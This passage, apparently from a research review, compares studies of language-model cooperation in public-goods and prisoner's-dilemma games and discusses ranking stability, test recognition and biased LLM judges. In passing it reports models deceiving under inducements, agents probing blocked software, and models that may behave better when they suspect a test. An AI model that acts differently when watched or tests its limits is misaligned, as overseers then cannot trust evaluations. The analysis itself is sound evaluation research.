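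The groups with managers were much steadier. When Seyedin and colleagues repeated that condition with a cost of 5 tokens instead of 3, no model's average contribution changed by more than one token, and the two rankings of the models correlated at 0.9. Most of the noise therefore seems to come from the silent baseline, at least for Gemini and DeepSeek.

If one set of games has a repeatability of 0.66, averaging about five such sets should raise it to 0.9. At two to five games per set, each model would need roughly 10 to 25 games.

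### One model, three scores

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 100%, 69% or almost 0% of the time without an institution, depending on the study. GPT-4o's cooperation varied similarly between two public goods games.

| | Seyedin and colleagues | Affonso | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100% | 69% | Near 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 99.7% | Not tested | About 20% (public goods) |
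| **Counted as cooperation** | Any contribution above zero | The cooperative action, averaged over ten games | The cooperative action |
| **Rounds** | 20 | Mostly 10 | 1 |
| **Opponents** | Copies of the same model | Fixed programs | Every combination of models |

Much of GPT-4o's gap comes from how the two studies define cooperation. In the game of Seyedin and colleagues, GPT-4o gave an average of 9.95 of its 20 tokens, or about 50%. Tewolde and colleagues let players give only everything or nothing, so a 20% cooperation rate means that GPT-4o gave 20% of its endowment on average. If we compare the share given instead, GPT-4o's gap shrinks from 80 points to 30, and Claude's from about 100 to about 50.

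Repetition probably explains much of the rest, since it alone greatly raised cooperation among the same models in the games of Tewolde and colleagues.

Opponents matter in repeated games too. In Affonso's games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually returned cooperation but rarely cooperated after a defection, so its score depended heavily on its mix of partners. Such a model would never face a defection when playing copies of itself that all give half their tokens. A single round has no earlier move to respond to, so opponents' moves can't explain the near-zero score.

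The payoffs don't explain the gap either. Contributors got back 0.32 of each token in Seyedin and colleagues' game and 0.5 in Tewolde and colleagues' game, so they lost less per token in the game where the models contributed less. Both prompts also told the models to maximise their own earnings or points.

Other differences between the prompts may still matter. Seyedin and colleagues asked for an amount, while Tewolde and colleagues asked for a probability for each action. A model can compromise in the first study by giving 10 tokens every round, but in the second it can only divide the probability between giving everything and giving nothing.

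Even two studies that both name GPT-4o may have tested different models. Tewolde and colleagues used the version dated 13 May 2024. Seyedin and colleagues used GPT-4o in June 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, and didn't specify the version. Behaviour can change considerably between versions, so comparing results across studies requires knowing exactly which version each study used.

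The three Claude scores are therefore compatible. For someone choosing a model for a single transaction with a stranger, the score near zero is the most relevant, even though Claude looks highly cooperative in two of the three studies.

### Predicting from one setting to another

Three studies from 2026 directly tested whether behaviour in one setting predicts behaviour in another, but none compared the same social dilemma with and without an institution. The study by Za and colleagues, described earlier and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July, came closest to making a forecast. Its forecasts from five to ten scenarios explained about half of the variance in behaviour. If the forecasts were unbiased, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between forecast and behaviour.

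That is good for so short a test, but a new institution could be harder to predict than another game of a familiar kind. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. If an institution also affected models in opposite ways, a model's earlier scores would be misleading. It would be sensible to include a few games with the planned institution among the five to ten scenarios.

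Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, studied a different kind of change. They gave ten models open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want." in two settings. One was an almost empty folder. The other was a set of realistic public-service files, such as budget proposals or hospital staffing tables. For several behaviours, they calculated how well the models' order in one setting matched their order in the other:

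| Behaviour | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ending the session without being cut off | 0.87 |
| Re-reading files | 0.81 |
| Producing a file or taking up a task of its own | 0.79 |
| Number of turns spent creating files | 0.76 |
| Number of turns spent testing limits, such as blocked software | 0.64 |
| Reading the records | 0.19 |

The 0.79 correlation for production comes mainly from four of the ten models. The other six produced nothing in the empty folder, so the baseline couldn't distinguish among them. Once they had real files, one of the six, Qwen2.5-7B, produced something in 18.3% of its runs, while another, Gemma-3-12B, still produced nothing. Repeating part of the experiment gave a correlation of 0.85, but the repeat covered one scenario and one prompt, and a newer Claude model replaced the original.

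The 0.19 for reading is hard to interpret because the measure changed between settings. The empty folder had only two files beyond the introductory ones, compared with nine to eleven in the realistic scenarios. Agents also read the records in 96.9% of runs with realistic files, which left few differences to rank. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that willingness to read records is unstable.

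A ranking can be stable without being useful. An empty file counted toward production as much as a good report did, and Apertus-8B, the most productive model, wrote only boilerplate in 64% of the runs in which it produced a file. The researchers' university chose Mistral-Small-2603 to advise applicants. That model was among the least productive, but none of its files in the test contradicted the records.

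In *ERPBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) changed the opponents instead. Six models each ran a simulated cereal company for six rounds on the same 100 business problems. In one setting, each model competed against five fixed programs, and in the other, the six models competed against one another. The study measured the company's final value, which reflects business success rather than cooperation.

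For each problem, Zhang and colleagues correlated the models' rankings in the two settings. The correlations averaged 0.18, and the same model won in both settings on only 21 problems. If the winners had been random, they would have matched on about 17.

The 0.18 probably understates how stable the rankings are. Each model played each problem only once in each setting, so each of the 100 correlations compares two noisy rankings of six models. Averaging each model's rank over all 100 problems reduces the noise, and the rankings based on those averages correlate at 0.71 between the two settings.

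Even that depends on the choice of average. When the same models are ranked by average company value, the correlation is −0.03, mainly because of Gemini. Gemini came last on 22% of the problems against fixed programs and had the lowest average value, although its average place was third. Against the other models, it never came last and had the highest average value. A gain of that size, averaged over 100 problems, can't plausibly be noise, so the change of opponents did affect Gemini. Zhang and colleagues didn't run either setting twice, so it is unclear how much the change reordered the other models.

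### Models that recognise a test

A baseline may also fail to predict behaviour because the model recognises the game or realises that it is being tested. A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma may repeat the textbook answer, as some of Bin Tareaf's small models seemed to. If a model picks up signs that it is being tested, it may instead behave better than it otherwise would.

Tewolde and colleagues left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels so that the models wouldn't recognize the games, but the payoffs were still visible. They suspect that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is so common in training data.

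Neutral labels also do little to hide that a game is a test, because a prompt that lists payoffs and asks for one of two labelled choices looks more like an experiment than a job. More realistic settings may not hide it either. The models in Andon Labs' vending-machine test of July 2026 identified the setting as a simulation but still broke price-fixing agreements, so recognising a simulation doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

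When Xu and colleagues piled up inducements to deceive, Claude Opus 5 may have deceived less because it noticed the manipulation. But an ordinary reluctance to do something increasingly improper could produce the same result.

Test recognition distorts a prediction most when it differs between the baseline and the institution. If a model gives 5 extra tokens whenever it suspects a test, and suspects one in both conditions, both scores are too high but the difference between them is correct. But a plain public goods game may be easier to recognise as a test than one with elections, salaries and private messages. The model would then look less generous under the institution than at baseline, even if the institution had no effect.

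A model's surroundings can change its behaviour whether or not it suspects a test. Kozachek and Srivastava found that agents spent an average of 0.87 turns per run testing limits in the empty folder and 0.34 with realistic files. The agents wrote that they needed an instruction in 1.2% of runs in the empty folder and 32.4% of runs with realistic files. These results show that behaviour in a bare setting can be a poor guide to behaviour in a workplace, though they don't show that the agents took the empty folder for a test.

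A better experiment would disguise both conditions equally well, for example as routine office work. After the last round, the researchers could ask each model what it thought the exercise was for. Asking earlier might reveal that it was a test.

### Judges from the same family

Programs can count contributions, but measuring honesty or motives usually requires interpreting text. Several of these studies used a language model as the judge, sometimes one from the same developer as a model it judged. A judge might score writing that resembles its own too generously, or interpret it differently.

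Seyedin and colleagues raise this concern about their own study, in which GPT-4o Mini interpreted messages from GPT-4o and the other models. (When they discuss the study's limits, they say the judge was GPT-4o itself.) If a promise had no explicit number, the judge classified the promised contribution as high, medium or low, which counted as about 17.5, 11 or 3.5 tokens.

That decision can determine whether an agent counts as honest. Suppose a GPT-4o agent writes that it will contribute generously and then gives 10 tokens, its usual amount in groups that could talk but had no manager. If the judge reads the message as "high", the agent has broken its promise by falling 7.5 tokens short, but if the judge reads it as "medium", the agent is only one token short and has kept it. A judge that interpreted GPT-4o's style slightly more leniently could therefore count many of its broken promises as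 kept.

The count of deal offers is more reliable, at least for the largest differences. Per 100 agent-rounds, Claude made 19.6 deal offers and Qwen made 19.2, while GPT-4o sent 17.7 private messages of any kind. GPT-4o would rank below both even if every one of its private messages had been a deal offer. Its position relative to DeepSeek is less certain, because the two would match if about 9% of GPT-4o's social messages were deal offers that the judge missed.

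In the study by Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was both a player and the judge of the players' written reasoning. As judge, it could choose from 15 possible motives, such as reciprocity or maximising one's own payoff. Any bias in its judgements would affect claims about why the models cooperated, including the finding that GPT-5.2 thought less than most models about influencing other players. It would not affect the scores, which come from the models' actions.

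Kozachek and Srivastava checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against seven practitioners who together rated 289 runs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa reached the target of 0.61 on seven of nine questions but was only 0.41 on how substantial a file was and 0.30 on system security. The practitioners also often disagreed with one another on those two questions, so the low values may not be due to errors by the judge.

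A judge can agree well with people overall and still be biased towards one model family. The runs included Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and if that model produced about a tenth of the rated runs, the judge could consistently rate it too leniently while agreeing well with people on the rest. Researchers could detect this by calculating agreement separately for each model, or by having a judge from another developer rate the same runs.
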